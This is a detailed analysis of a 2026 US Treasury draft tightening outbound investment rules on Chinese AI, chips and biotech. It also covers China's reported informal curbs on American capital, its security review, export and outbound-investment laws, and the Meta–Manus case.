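Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably had Manus in mind. In 2025 Treasury examined the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus and, by Rhodium's account, struggled to justify the review because Manus had moved to Singapore.

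### Chips, biotechnology and the Pentagon's list

The draft would move AI into the prohibited category, leaving mostly chip deals in the notifiable one. Investors would have to report deals with companies that make, test or assemble any chip the draft does not prohibit, and with makers of equipment for older generations of chips. The prohibited category would also take in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need to read data fast enough, and the optical components that carry data between processors in large computing centres. Rhodium Group notes that these additions bring AI data centre hardware into the programme, so the draft would restrict American investment in some of Chinese AI developers' suppliers as well as in the developers.

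The draft would prohibit an otherwise notifiable deal if the company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. The Pentagon's list is known as the 1260H list, after the section of the 2021 defence act that requires it. Part 850 already prohibits such deals with companies on several other blacklists. According to Rhodium Group, the draft also covers companies whose affiliates or subsidiaries are on a list, so an investor in a chip-testing firm would have to check its sister companies too. The 1260H list would make almost no difference for AI deals, since the draft prohibits them whether or not the company is listed.

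Biotechnology is the one sector that Treasury added on its own initiative. Rhodium's analysts had expected it to begin by requiring notices, to learn about the risks, and perhaps to ban a few niches with obvious military uses. Treasury went straight to prohibition, mostly without technical limits. WilmerHale lists the activities, which include using biological systems to make or modify:

- dangerous agents and toxins;
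- explosives and propellants;
- new materials, such as coatings that repair themselves;
- biofuels;
- pharmaceutical compounds, from small molecules to vaccines and gene therapies.

The list also includes brain-computer interfaces, some manufacturing equipment, gene sequencing tools, and bioinformatics tools, so a Chinese company that uses its own AI to design drugs could fall under two separate prohibitions.

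Ordinary drug licensing would generally remain legal, because an American company that pays for the right to sell a Chinese drug acquires no stake in the company that developed it. The rules could cover a licence that comes with shares or a joint venture, as MichBio's *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions* explains. Treasury seems less sure about restricting pharmaceuticals than AI. It acknowledges that the restrictions could harm national security by creating public health risks or hurting American businesses, and asks whether the pharmaceutical part should cover only advanced or frontier technologies.

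### Small deals and penalties

Part 850 has no general minimum investment size, and accounts of the draft differ on whether it would add one. Wiseman and Tang report that the rules would apply only to investments above $50,000. On the other reading, the $50,000 minimum would limit only the duty to notify, and the prohibitions would apply to deals of any size. The Act does not settle this because it leaves the size of the exemption to Treasury.

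The difference is large for AI, because the draft prohibits AI deals instead of requiring notice of them. Suppose an American engineer wants to put $25,000 into a former classmate's AI startup in Shenzhen. If the floor applies to everything, the engineer can invest. If it applies only to notifiable deals, the engineer can't. An investor would be safer assuming that the ban has no minimum. Neither reading would have helped Amidi, whose fund's investment in Noematrix was above the floor.

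The draft would change the penalties less than the prohibitions. It keeps the current ceiling on civil penalties, which is the maximum under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and Treasury's power to make an investor sell a prohibited stake. But that power would cover more investments. Until now, an investor who failed to report a stake in a small robotics startup has risked a fine like Amidi's. Under the draft, the same purchase would be illegal from the start, and Treasury could order the investor to sell, probably at a poor price because buyers would know the seller had no choice.

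### Reactions and the next step

Treasury issued the proposal during an already shaky truce between Washington and Beijing, and Beijing is building up its own outbound restrictions, as Rhodium Group points out.

American lawyers disagree about how much the draft would change. WilmerHale calls it a "major expansion", while Wiley describes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries covered. Wiley's description fits the procedures, since investors would still apply the test themselves, file most notices after the fact and face the same maximum penalties. But WilmerHale's is more accurate for investors in private Chinese AI companies. Nearly all the AI deals that are now allowed if reported would become illegal, along with many that do not have to be reported.

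Rhodium's analysts were surprised that an administration that has often preferred to bargain with Beijing over technology proposed such broad prohibitions. They read the draft as a sign that competition over AI limits how far President Trump will go to make deals. They also expect Washington to press its trading partners for similar rules, because European and other investors could replace Americans if only Americans were banned.

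Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal shows markets that Washington is tracking where American capital goes and what it helps build. The biotechnology industry has been less supportive. John Crowley, head of the trade association BIO, acknowledges a security concern but warned that "We cannot restrict our way to success", according to MichBio.

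The public can comment until 7 December 2026, which leaves Treasury 96 days to read the comments and finish the rules by the statutory deadline. Treasury may well change some details of the proposal, as it did with the limit on commitments to foreign funds when it wrote Part 850. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told Wiseman and Tang that the draft is "just the first step in a fairly long process".

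The final rules will state when they take effect, and the Act requires Treasury to give investors a reasonable time to comply. Until the rules take effect, Part 850 applies, so an American fund can still close a notifiable deal with a Beijing AI developer as long as it reports the deal.

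## What Chinese regulators reportedly told AI companies in April 2026

If Bloomberg's report of 24 April 2026 is right, a Beijing AI developer may refuse an American fund's money even if the fund complies with Part 850. Outsiders can judge the reported guidance only from that one anonymously sourced report, the NDRC's short denial four weeks later and the deals companies have made since.

### Bloomberg's report

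According to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*, several agencies had spent the previous weeks telling private firms to reject capital of American origin in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval. The NDRC is the only agency that the report names as giving this instruction. The sourcing varies from company to company:

| Company | Reported restriction | Bloomberg's source |
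|---|---|---|
| Several private technology firms | Refuse American capital in funding rounds without explicit approval | People familiar with the matter |
| Moonshot AI | The same guidance, from the NDRC | One person |
| StepFun, a model developer in Shanghai | Similar instructions | One other person |
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Do not approve secondary sales to American investors without government approval | One person for the detail, several for the decision to restrict |

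The NDRC, the Ministry of Commerce and the three companies did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Reuters relayed the story the same day but said it could not immediately verify it. Much of the later coverage also repeats Bloomberg, so the number of articles is a poor guide to how well established the guidance is.

The report is also unclear about how far the policy had progressed. It first says that regulators "plan to restrict" American investment, then that they have already told companies what to do. Officials may have instructed some companies early while they worked on a general rule, or Bloomberg may have described one policy in two ways. Fortune (2026) took the report to describe rules that Beijing was still considering.

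Regulators treated ByteDance separately, perhaps because it has less need of new money. Bloomberg noted that it wasn't clear the company would seek more from outside investors. But Americans could still buy shares from existing shareholders. Private companies often have a say in who may buy their shares, and the reported restriction would have ByteDance withhold its consent to such sales.

Reuters first reported that officials had told ByteDance not to allow such sales, then corrected this to say that regulators had "decided on" the restrictions. The regulators may therefore have set a policy for ByteDance without telling the company, whereas Moonshot and StepFun, if Bloomberg's sources were right, had already received their instructions.

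### The NDRC's denial

On 22 May, a reporter at an NDRC press conference asked whether Beijing planned to make Chinese firms refuse American capital. According to Reuters, spokesperson Li Chao replied, "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment." Li added that foreign investment must comply with Chinese law and not harm China's national security or interests. The official account in People's Daily, *China never barred tech firms from accepting foreign investment* (2026), includes the same condition and says China will "properly manage risks".

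Read literally, Li's answer is compatible with Bloomberg's report. Li denied that the government had required companies to refuse foreign investment, while Bloomberg had reported that some companies needed approval to take American money. Those companies could still accept investment from other countries, and from the US with permission. An official might also not regard guidance as a requirement if no law or published order backed it. Li's condition about national security leaves room for the government to review American investments case by case, which China's security review law already allows in some cases.

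But Li was answering a question about American capital, and many listeners will have taken the reply as a denial of the whole story. MLex's *China denies plans to restrict US investment in AI startups* (2026) presented it that way. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the NDRC had denied pressuring companies to turn down foreign investment. If Li meant that no official had given any such instruction, either the denial or Bloomberg's report is wrong.

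Bloomberg probably had the main point right. Several sources gave it details about particular companies. Li could have said that AI companies could take American money without asking the government, but did not. The NDRC also had a reason to sound reassuring. A month earlier, it had ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, and Reuters says the order had alarmed startups and foreign businesses.

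The exact instruction is much less certain. Officials could have advised Moonshot to consult the NDRC before accepting American money, without threatening to refuse permission, or they could have told it to accept none. Either instruction could have led to much the same story.

### How informal guidance works

Chinese regulators often tell companies what they want in a meeting or phone call instead of issuing a rule. This practice is called "window guidance", a term best known from the central bank's instructions to commercial banks about lending. Bloomberg does not say whether officials gave the April guidance orally or in writing, but the guidance fits the pattern of private instructions to selected companies.

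This method is quick and flexible for regulators. They can choose to speak only to the companies that worry them, make exceptions, and change their minds without announcing it. They don't have to define their terms or defend them in public. The US Treasury, by comparison, took fifteen months and two rounds of public comment to write Part 850.

Investors are worse off because a fund's lawyers can't read the instruction, and the fund may learn of it only if the company mentions it. A founder who has received such an instruction could instead tell an American fund that the round is full.

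The ride-hailing company Didi shows what can happen when a company goes against a regulator's advice. Before Didi's New York listing in June 2021, China's internet regulator suggested that it wait and check its data security, *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the time. Didi listed anyway, and within days officials announced a data privacy investigation. Didi eventually had to leave the New York exchange, according to *Fortune*. In 2022 the regulator fined Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws, so it did not need to punish the company for ignoring its advice.

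Fortune pairs Didi with the payments company Ant Group, whose stock market listing officials halted in 2020 after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation in a speech. Ant's case involved public criticism rather than ignored guidance, but founders could draw the same lesson from both. Neither case involved American investment in AI, so neither shows what would happen to a developer that took American money without asking.

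AI developers also need official goodwill to list in Hong Kong. A mainland company has to file with China's securities regulator before listing there, and Moonshot and StepFun were both considering Hong Kong listings when Bloomberg published its report. StepFun was already dismantling its offshore holding structure to meet regulators' requirements, even though this could take months and bring a large tax bill. If either company had ignored the guidance on American money, officials could have delayed its listing without mentioning the guidance.

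StepFun's recent troubles show how much such a company can depend on officials. On 24 November 2026, China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Communist Party chief in Shanghai, who had championed the company. StepFun suspended its Hong Kong listing soon afterwards, according to *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Analysts told Reuters that government funding and ties to powerful officials help determine which Chinese AI companies attract investment and go public. A company that depends on officials has good reason to follow even instructions that it doubts are legally binding.

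### What the guidance leaves open

An investor trying to follow the guidance would need answers to several questions that neither Bloomberg nor the NDRC has addressed:

- **What counts as American capital?** Bloomberg's phrase "capital of US origin" suggests that the source of the money matters more than the fund manager's nationality, but it is a journalist's paraphrase of an instruction presumably given in Chinese.
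- **Do limited partners count?** American pension funds and endowments have been major backers of China-focused venture funds. If a Hong Kong fund with 10% of its money from a Texas pension plan counts as American, the guidance affects many more deals than if only American managers count.
- **Can existing American shareholders invest again?** The guidance might override any right they have to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. It might also apply when an American converts a note bought years earlier into shares.
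- **Does it apply to a stock market listing?** Bloomberg mentions only funding rounds, but American funds may also buy new shares in a listing.
- **How does a company get approval?** It isn't known which agency decides, what documents it needs, how long it takes or whether it has to give reasons. The NDRC's security review office is an obvious candidate, but Bloomberg does not say that it handles these requests.
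- **How long does the guidance last?** Bloomberg gives no end date. Officials could have withdrawn it already, or extended it to other companies.
- **What is the penalty?** No fine or order to sell the shares appears in the report.

Bloomberg Law's *China Venture Capital Boosting Parallel Funds for US Investors* (2026) reported on 28 April that at least two Chinese fund managers known for backing leading AI companies had recently used parallel funds. One fund holds the Americans' money and stays out of restricted sectors, while a second invests for everyone else. The managers designed this arrangement with the American rules in mind, but it might also satisfy the Chinese guidance, even on a strict reading, because an AI company could take money only from the second fund.

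### Who has invested since April

If Moonshot and StepFun were following the guidance, their later rounds should have no new American investors unless the Chinese government approved them. But Part 850 could produce the same result. Kimi K3 is so close to the prohibition threshold that an American fund might avoid Moonshot because of the US rules, whatever the NDRC had told the company.

Moonshot has had little trouble raising money. In March it was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. It had completed a $2 billion round by early May, and by June it was seeking another $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation, in its third round in six months, according to Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the summer round raised $3.5 billion, well above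 the $1 billion to $2 billion Moonshot first sought, at a valuation of $35 billion (the figure in the title is in Singapore dollars). In August, the company opened a final round before its planned listing, at a valuation of $50 billion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

These totals are not broken down by investors' nationality, so they can't show whether Moonshot turned Americans away. They do suggest that obeying the guidance would have had little effect on its fundraising, because a company with more offers than it can accept can refuse one group of investors and still fill its round.

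Moonshot was also taking apart its offshore structure by June, according to *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), by the Chinese business column 节点财经. The change could make any limit on US investment easier to enforce, because Chinese authorities can see who owns a mainland company more easily than who owns a Cayman Islands parent.

StepFun raised nearly $2.5 billion in May from a group that included the electronics manufacturers Huaqin and Longcheer, the image sensor maker OmniVision, the telecoms company ZTE and the Hong Kong government's investment company, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). Tencent also invested, for the third time, according to 鉅亨網's *#階躍星辰 新聞*. All of these investors are from mainland China or Hong Kong.

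That fits the guidance, but StepFun's earlier named investors were also Chinese. 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) lists Tencent, a Shanghai state investment company, and the venture firms 5Y Capital and Qiming among the backers of its December 2024 round. In January 2026, 5Y Capital and Tencent invested again, alongside Huaqin and the trading company Xiamen ITG. Any American money in those rounds may have come from limited partners in Chinese venture firms, who aren't named on such lists.

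The May round relied more on manufacturers and less on venture firms, which would tend to reduce the American share. But StepFun also had commercial reasons to choose manufacturers. It puts its models into phones and cars, so companies that make phones and their components are natural partners. StepFun may also have chosen many of the investors before it heard from the NDRC, since news that the deal was nearly complete came on 8 May, two weeks after Bloomberg's report.

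An American fund publicly joining one of these rounds would be better evidence. If the fund said the NDRC had approved its investment, that would confirm an approval process exists. If it invested without seeking approval and faced no consequences, the guidance would look narrower or weaker than Bloomberg described.

### ByteDance's shares

The reported restriction on ByteDance applies to Americans buying shares, not selling them. Existing holders were trading large blocks before April. In November 2025, the Chinese venture firm Capital Today bought shares from a Bank of China investment company at a price that valued ByteDance at $480 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). The Standard's *ByteDance valued at 550 billion in proposed share sale by General Atlantic* reported that the American firm General Atlantic was selling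 part of its stake in February 2026 at a $550 billion valuation. KrASIA's *General Atlantic sells ByteDance stake* said that the parties expected to close the deal in March. Such a sale would conflict with the restriction only if the buyer were also American.

In November 2026, ByteDance offered to buy back up to $6 billion of its shares at a valuation of about $400 billion. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* first reported the offer, based on a letter to shareholders. The buyback is consistent with the restriction because American holders who accept will reduce their stakes and no American buyer is involved. But ByteDance has not said which investors will sell, and it made a similar offer a year earlier, before any report of restrictions on American buyers.

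The buyback price is weak evidence that shutting out American buyers has lowered the value of ByteDance's shares. It is at least a third below the price of private trades in June, which valued the company at more than $600 billion, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by 金融界's *消息称字节跳动暂不考虑上市，估值有望破万亿美元* (2026). But the gap was nearly as large before the guidance, when the 2025 buyback valued ByteDance at a little over $330 billion, about 31% below the price that Capital Today paid that November. The prices also come from different months.

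ByteDance can also raise dollars without selling shares. In September it borrowed $29.6 billion from banks, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). An ordinary loan gives the banks no stake in the company, and Bloomberg's report does not mention lending.

The restriction could now matter more to Americans who already own ByteDance shares. The company had until December 2026 to go public or give outside shareholders the right to sell back their entire stakes. It now proposes to move that deadline to 11 December 2030, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026). If shareholders agree, those who want to sell before then will have to rely on limited buybacks or find a private buyer, and American buyers may need Beijing's permission.

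## China's written powers over foreign investment and departing technology

China's main published investment laws don't require an AI company to get approval for an investment just because the investor is American. The closest requirement is the security review, which covers foreign investors of every nationality and mainly concerns those who gain control of a company. Other laws, which restrict what leaves China, can stop an AI company from moving abroad or handing its technology to a foreign buyer, but they don't stop an American fund from buying its shares.

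| Instrument | What it covers | Who applies it | Status | Are Americans treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Investment Law | Foreign investment in general | Several ministries | In force since January 2020 | No, but it permits retaliation |
| Security review measures | Foreign investment that may affect national security | NDRC and Ministry of Commerce | In force since January 2021 | No |
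| Technology export catalogue | Transfers of listed technologies out of China | Commerce and science ministries | July 2025 version in force | No |
| October 2026 draft catalogue | 40 more technologies, 23 of them in AI | The same ministries | Proposed, though a registration duty already applies | Not by name, but members of one international body get easier terms |
| Outbound investment regulation | Investment abroad by Chinese companies and residents | NDRC and Ministry of Commerce | In force since July 2026 | No, but it permits retaliation |

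### The security review

The Foreign Investment Law lets foreigners invest on the same terms as Chinese investors, except in a list of restricted industries. It also provides for a security review, and the 2021 measures set out the procedure. An English text is in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a United Nations collection of investment laws.

Investors must file for review in two situations. The first is when they invest in the defence industry, its suppliers, or land near military sites. This applies to a stake of any size, as the International Bar Association's *China issues new foreign investment security review measures* explains. The second is when an investment gives a foreigner "actual control" of a company in an important sector, such as energy, transport, finance, information technology, internet services or "key technologies".

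The list doesn't name AI, but a leading model developer would probably fall under key technologies or information technology. Conventus Law (2021) notes that the measures set no standard for what makes a product or service "important", so the reviewers decide. A founder with a small AI product therefore can't tell from the text whether the company is in a covered sector. The parties can consult the review office before they file, and the office can order them to file if it thinks they are required to.

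Either the foreign investor or the Chinese party must file before the deal goes ahead. The review then has up to three stages:

1. The office has 15 working days from receiving a complete application to decide whether the deal needs a review.
2. A general review takes up to 30 working days and ends with clearance or a decision to look further.
3. A special review takes up to 60 working days, which the office can extend in special circumstances. It can clear the deal, clear it on conditions that the parties accept in writing, or prohibit it.

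The parties may not carry out the investment during the review. Its three stages total 105 working days, or about five months, without an extension. Time spent supplying extra documents doesn't count toward that total, and changing the deal restarts the review period. Moonshot raised money so often in 2026 that a full review of one funding round could have lasted until the company had started the next.

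If the office prohibits a deal that has already closed, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The office used this power against Meta's purchase of Manus. It can give the same order if the parties refuse to file, obtain clearance with false documents, or break the conditions of clearance and refuse to correct the breach. The measures contain no fines, but they provide for a negative entry in the national credit records, which other agencies can use to penalise the party.

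An investor who loses a security review has almost no legal recourse. The measures contain no appeal procedure, and Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes a lawful review decision final. Lawyers generally take this to rule out both administrative appeals and lawsuits. The investor's best chance to influence the result is therefore before the decision, by offering conditions or changing the deal.

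The measures cover indirect investment, so a company can't avoid the review by using a Cayman Islands parent. According to O'Melveny, buying an offshore company can trigger a review if that company has a subsidiary in China. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that regulators give more weight to where a company developed its technology and where its staff, data and research are than to where its holding company is registered.

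The legal limit of this approach is unclear. The measures define foreign investment as activity within China, and in *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, the research firm Trivium China asks how that applies to a company that has already left. It suggests two possible answers, that the company may still have some presence in China or that its technology should never have left. A startup could avoid review under the first by closing every Chinese office and subsidiary, but would remain subject to review for much longer under the second.

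### Whether a minority stake needs review

Most venture investments buy a small part of a company, so the reach of the security review depends on what counts as actual control. The measures give three tests, and an investor who meets any one of them has control:

- It holds at least half of the shares. (UNCTAD's translation has "more than 50%", but Conventus Law includes exactly half.)
- It holds less than half, but its votes can significantly affect decisions of the board or the shareholders.
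- It can significantly affect the company's business decisions, staffing, finances or technology in some other way.

Suppose a California fund buys 2% of a Beijing model developer and receives quarterly reports but no board seat. The investment meets none of the tests, so the fund doesn't have to file unless the developer is in a defence-related field. Suppose instead that it leads the round, buys 20%, takes a board seat and can veto the annual budget and the choice of finance chief. Those rights could well meet the second or third test, and a cautious lawyer would at least consult the office.

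Venture investors often ask for rights like these, so minority stakes are not automatically exempt. The measures cover some lead investors but leave out most of the others in a round. They also contain no rule for adding up the stakes of several foreign funds, even though five American funds that each hold 4% and normally vote together might have the influence of one 20% holder.

Article 2, however, makes any foreign investment that "affects or may affect national security" subject to review, without mentioning control. Government agencies, companies and members of the public can also propose that the office review a deal. Officials could argue that these clauses allow them to examine a 2% stake. But the office's express power to demand a filing and the penalties for failing to file cover only defence-related and controlling investments. On the most natural reading, a fund that takes a small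 passive stake in a civilian AI company without asking the office first commits no violation.

American law had a similar gap, because CFIUS used to examine mainly deals that gave a foreign investor control. Zhou recounts that Congress extended CFIUS's authority in 2018 to certain non-controlling investments in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. China has made no comparable change to the text of its 2021 measures.

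If Bloomberg described it correctly, the April 2026 guidance would therefore add a great deal to the written law, though little for acquisitions or large stakes with strong rights, where the parties may already have to file. The reported approval requirement has no minimum stake, so it would apply to a passive investor with a 2% stake, whom the measures do not cover. The reported restriction on ByteDance would also go beyond the filing duty, because an American who buys a small block of shares from another investor gains no control.

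A milder instruction to consult the NDRC first would fit the written procedure better, since the measures already offer consultation. But the measures make consultation voluntary, and they don't require a company to wait for permission if it has no duty to file.

The guidance would also single out Americans, whereas the measures apply to "foreign investors" without naming a country. The measures extend to investors from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan when national security is at stake. A French fund and an American fund buying the same shares with the same rights have the same duty to file. Reviewers can still consider nationality when judging the risk, and Zhou expects the greatest difficulty when the buyer is a major American company.

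China does have a written basis for treating Americans worse, because Article 40 of its Foreign Investment Law lets it respond in kind to a country that discriminates against Chinese investment. But a response under Article 40 would be open retaliation, which is hard to reconcile with the NDRC's denial in May 2026.

The rules for buying shares on a stock exchange are less settled. The measures leave China's securities regulator to write rules for foreign purchases of domestic companies' listed shares that may affect national security. Unlike Part 850, the measures contain no general exemption for listed shares. An ordinary investor who buys a few hundred shares is unlikely to face a review, but a foreign company that builds up a large stake in a listed AI developer could.

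### The technology export catalogue

Chinese law controls technology exports through a catalogue that the commerce and science ministries have revised several times since 2001. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires companies to get a licence to export a longer list of others. The latest adopted version in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, dates from July 2025. That revision mainly concerned industries other than AI and added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries.

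An ordinary funding round needs no export licence, because buying new shares in a Beijing developer brings money into China and takes no technology out. An acquisition may need one if the buyer wants the source code, the training methods or the engineers who know them. The catalogue can then obstruct a deal that has passed the security review, because without a licence the buyer would own the company but be unable to use its technology abroad.

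The catalogue covered some AI before 2026. One restricted entry covered "interactive interface" technology, including speech recognition, microphone arrays and voice wake-up, according to Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment to the Catalogs* (2022). The draft amendment would have narrowed the entry to technology for Chinese and minority languages. Such an entry fits voice assistants better than modern models that write software or run teams of agents.

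### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, the ministries proposed extending the catalogue to cover much more AI technology. Their draft would add 40 technologies, 14 to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters, information processing and the design of some advanced AI chips.

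The ministries took comments until 15 November, according to their Announcement No. 48. The new bans and licence requirements will not take effect until the ministries adopt a final list.

The proposed bans are fairly specific. According to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation, they include:

- technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code;
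- large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive data;
- high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

Companies could export restricted technologies with a licence. Restricted technologies include AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, and models with certain capabilities or more than 2 trillion parameters, according to China Money Network (2026). Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, well below that threshold, but a smaller model could still be restricted because of its capabilities.

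Part 850 uses training compute instead of parameters, and the two measures can classify the same model differently. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters might activate only 20 billion of them for each token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly an eighth of the level at which Part 850 bans American investment. If the Chinese draft counts all parameters, the same model would be large enough to need an export licence.

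Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would be an export, but letting the customer send it questions over the internet would not. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the same distinction. The ministry's explanation also exempts apps, web services and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. A developer could therefore sell its services in America but would need a licence to give an American company the model itself.

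The ministries would make it easy to publish models openly. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would fall outside the controls. An exporter making a new open-source release of restricted technology would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would in effect let it export as soon as it files. The same process would apply to Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad and to joint research that uses foreign resources.

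A developer might therefore be able to publish its model's weights for anyone to download, including Meta or Google, but need an ordinary licence to transfer the same model privately to either company. The rule makes more sense if the ministries mainly want to keep control of what a company does not publish, such as its training code and data.

It also looks milder on open models than some of the earlier discussions. In July 2026, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarised a report, based on two people involved, that the commerce ministry had consulted leading AI companies about keeping star startups out of Western hands and limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights.

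The commerce ministry says the revision is not aimed at any country. The proposed entries depend on the technology, so an export to France would need the same licence as one to the United States. The one exception is that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, would get more help with exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Americans would be at a disadvantage in such projects if their country were not a member, as would everyone else outside the organisation.

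### Registration before export

One part of the October announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register with the commerce ministry first. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October, and it lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

A company must register if it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad. It must also register if the technology's owner or "actual controller" changes to a foreign entity, even if no files or engineers leave China. An American company's purchase of a Beijing developer that owns a listed technology would therefore trigger registration. A venture fund's purchase of a 2% stake normally would not, because the founders would still control the company.

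The registration form covers the parties, the technology's destination and purpose, and the value of the export. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, much as American investors have to decide whether Part 850 applies to them. Because the announcement describes registration rather than licensing, it gives the ministry no stated power to refuse. But officials learn about the deal while they can still intervene under another law, such as the security review measures.

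### Chinese investment abroad

China's outbound investment regulation, like the American programme, restricts what domestic investors put into foreign companies, but it is much broader and covers every industry.

The regulation took effect on 1 July 2026, too late for the NDRC to use it when it blocked the Manus deal. *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, gives this date, as do Haynes Boone and other law firms. China Money Network, summarising a newspaper article, treats 1 June as the effective date, but that is when the government published the regulation. Haynes Boone's *China’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) dates the regulation to 5 May, which is probably when Premier Li Qiang signed the decree.

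The regulation covers companies, other organisations and individual residents of China. An investment can be money, shares, financing or a guarantee, if it brings ownership, control or similar rights abroad. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) warns that even a founder without Chinese citizenship may be covered, because running a business with substantial operations in China usually requires spending time there.

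This definition seems to cover the first step in building a Cayman Islands structure, when a founder living in Beijing sets up a company in the British Virgin Islands. The founder's obligations in practice are less certain. Xie, Huang and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun note that detailed rules have yet to be issued for individuals and for reinvesting assets that a Chinese investor already holds abroad.

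Article 13 bars companies from using foreign investments to get around the technology export catalogue. An investor may not transfer prohibited technology abroad, or restricted technology without a licence. According to CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities*, a transfer can consist of sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there, giving guidance across the border or training foreign colleagues. Mayer Brown says some investors previously regarded these practices as a legal grey area.

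Suppose a Beijing startup sets up a subsidiary in Singapore and sends ten engineers there to rebuild its agent. Article 13 doesn't prohibit the move if the underlying technology isn't in the catalogue. The startup needs a licence if the technology is restricted, even when the engineers carry the knowledge only in their heads. Adopting the October draft would require licences for more AI technologies, so it would also widen the reach of Article 13.

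Xie and colleagues advise AI companies to check whether staff abroad can access systems, model parameters or research environments in China, because a startup might transfer technology through remote access alone. Article 14 also keeps China's separate data laws in force, so a company may need a security assessment before it sends certain training data or user records to its foreign subsidiary.

The regulation also creates a security review, led by the NDRC and the commerce ministry, for investments abroad. Further rules are still needed to set its scope and filing thresholds. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects that the review could reach deals and restructurings carried out entirely offshore, wherever the companies are registered. If so, officials would have a second way to deal with a startup that has moved its parent company to Singapore, without having to show that a foreigner is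 investing within China.

Penalties include a fine of up to 10% of the investment, confiscation of illegal gains and a one- to three-year ban on investing abroad. Executives can be fined up to 100,000 yuan each. The authorities can also order an investor to sell what it bought, even after the deal has closed. Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* notes that these penalties are in addition to those in export control and data law, and that serious cases can go to criminal prosecutors. For a founder whose offshore company has little money but valuable technology, a forced sale or prosecution would matter far more than the fine.

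Like the Foreign Investment Law, the regulation names no country but allows retaliation. Officials can act against foreign governments, companies and people who discriminate against Chinese investors. Article 24 lets them put people on a countermeasures list for helping to make or carry out discriminatory measures against China. Mayer Brown warns that a foreign company might expose itself to such action just by complying with its own country's restrictions on Chinese investors or investments.

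These articles probably do not threaten an American fund that turns down a Beijing startup because of Part 850, since they mainly protect Chinese investors abroad and the startup is seeking investment at home. But Article 24 is broad enough that officials could try to apply it to someone who carries out American investment restrictions, if they first decided that those restrictions violated international law or basic norms.

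### Staff who leave

Another State Council regulation, on leaving and entering China, took effect on 15 September 2026. According to *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), the regulation connects technology export controls to the rules on travel abroad but adds no general requirement to get permission to leave. An AI engineer can still take a holiday in Singapore or accept a job there without a special exit permit. The legal risk comes from what the engineer does with controlled technology after arriving.

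## The Manus case under both governments' rules

Manus is an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, a startup with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. Over the next fourteen months, the US Treasury questioned an American fund about its stake in the startup, and China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the company.

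### Benchmark's investment and Treasury's inquiry

The Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in Manus. The deal database Datasite (2025) dates the round to 25 April 2025 and lists Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (also known as HongShan) as other investors. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) puts the company's valuation before the Meta deal at $500 million. If that was the valuation in Benchmark's round, the $75 million bought 15% of the company, or 13% if the $500 million excluded the new money.

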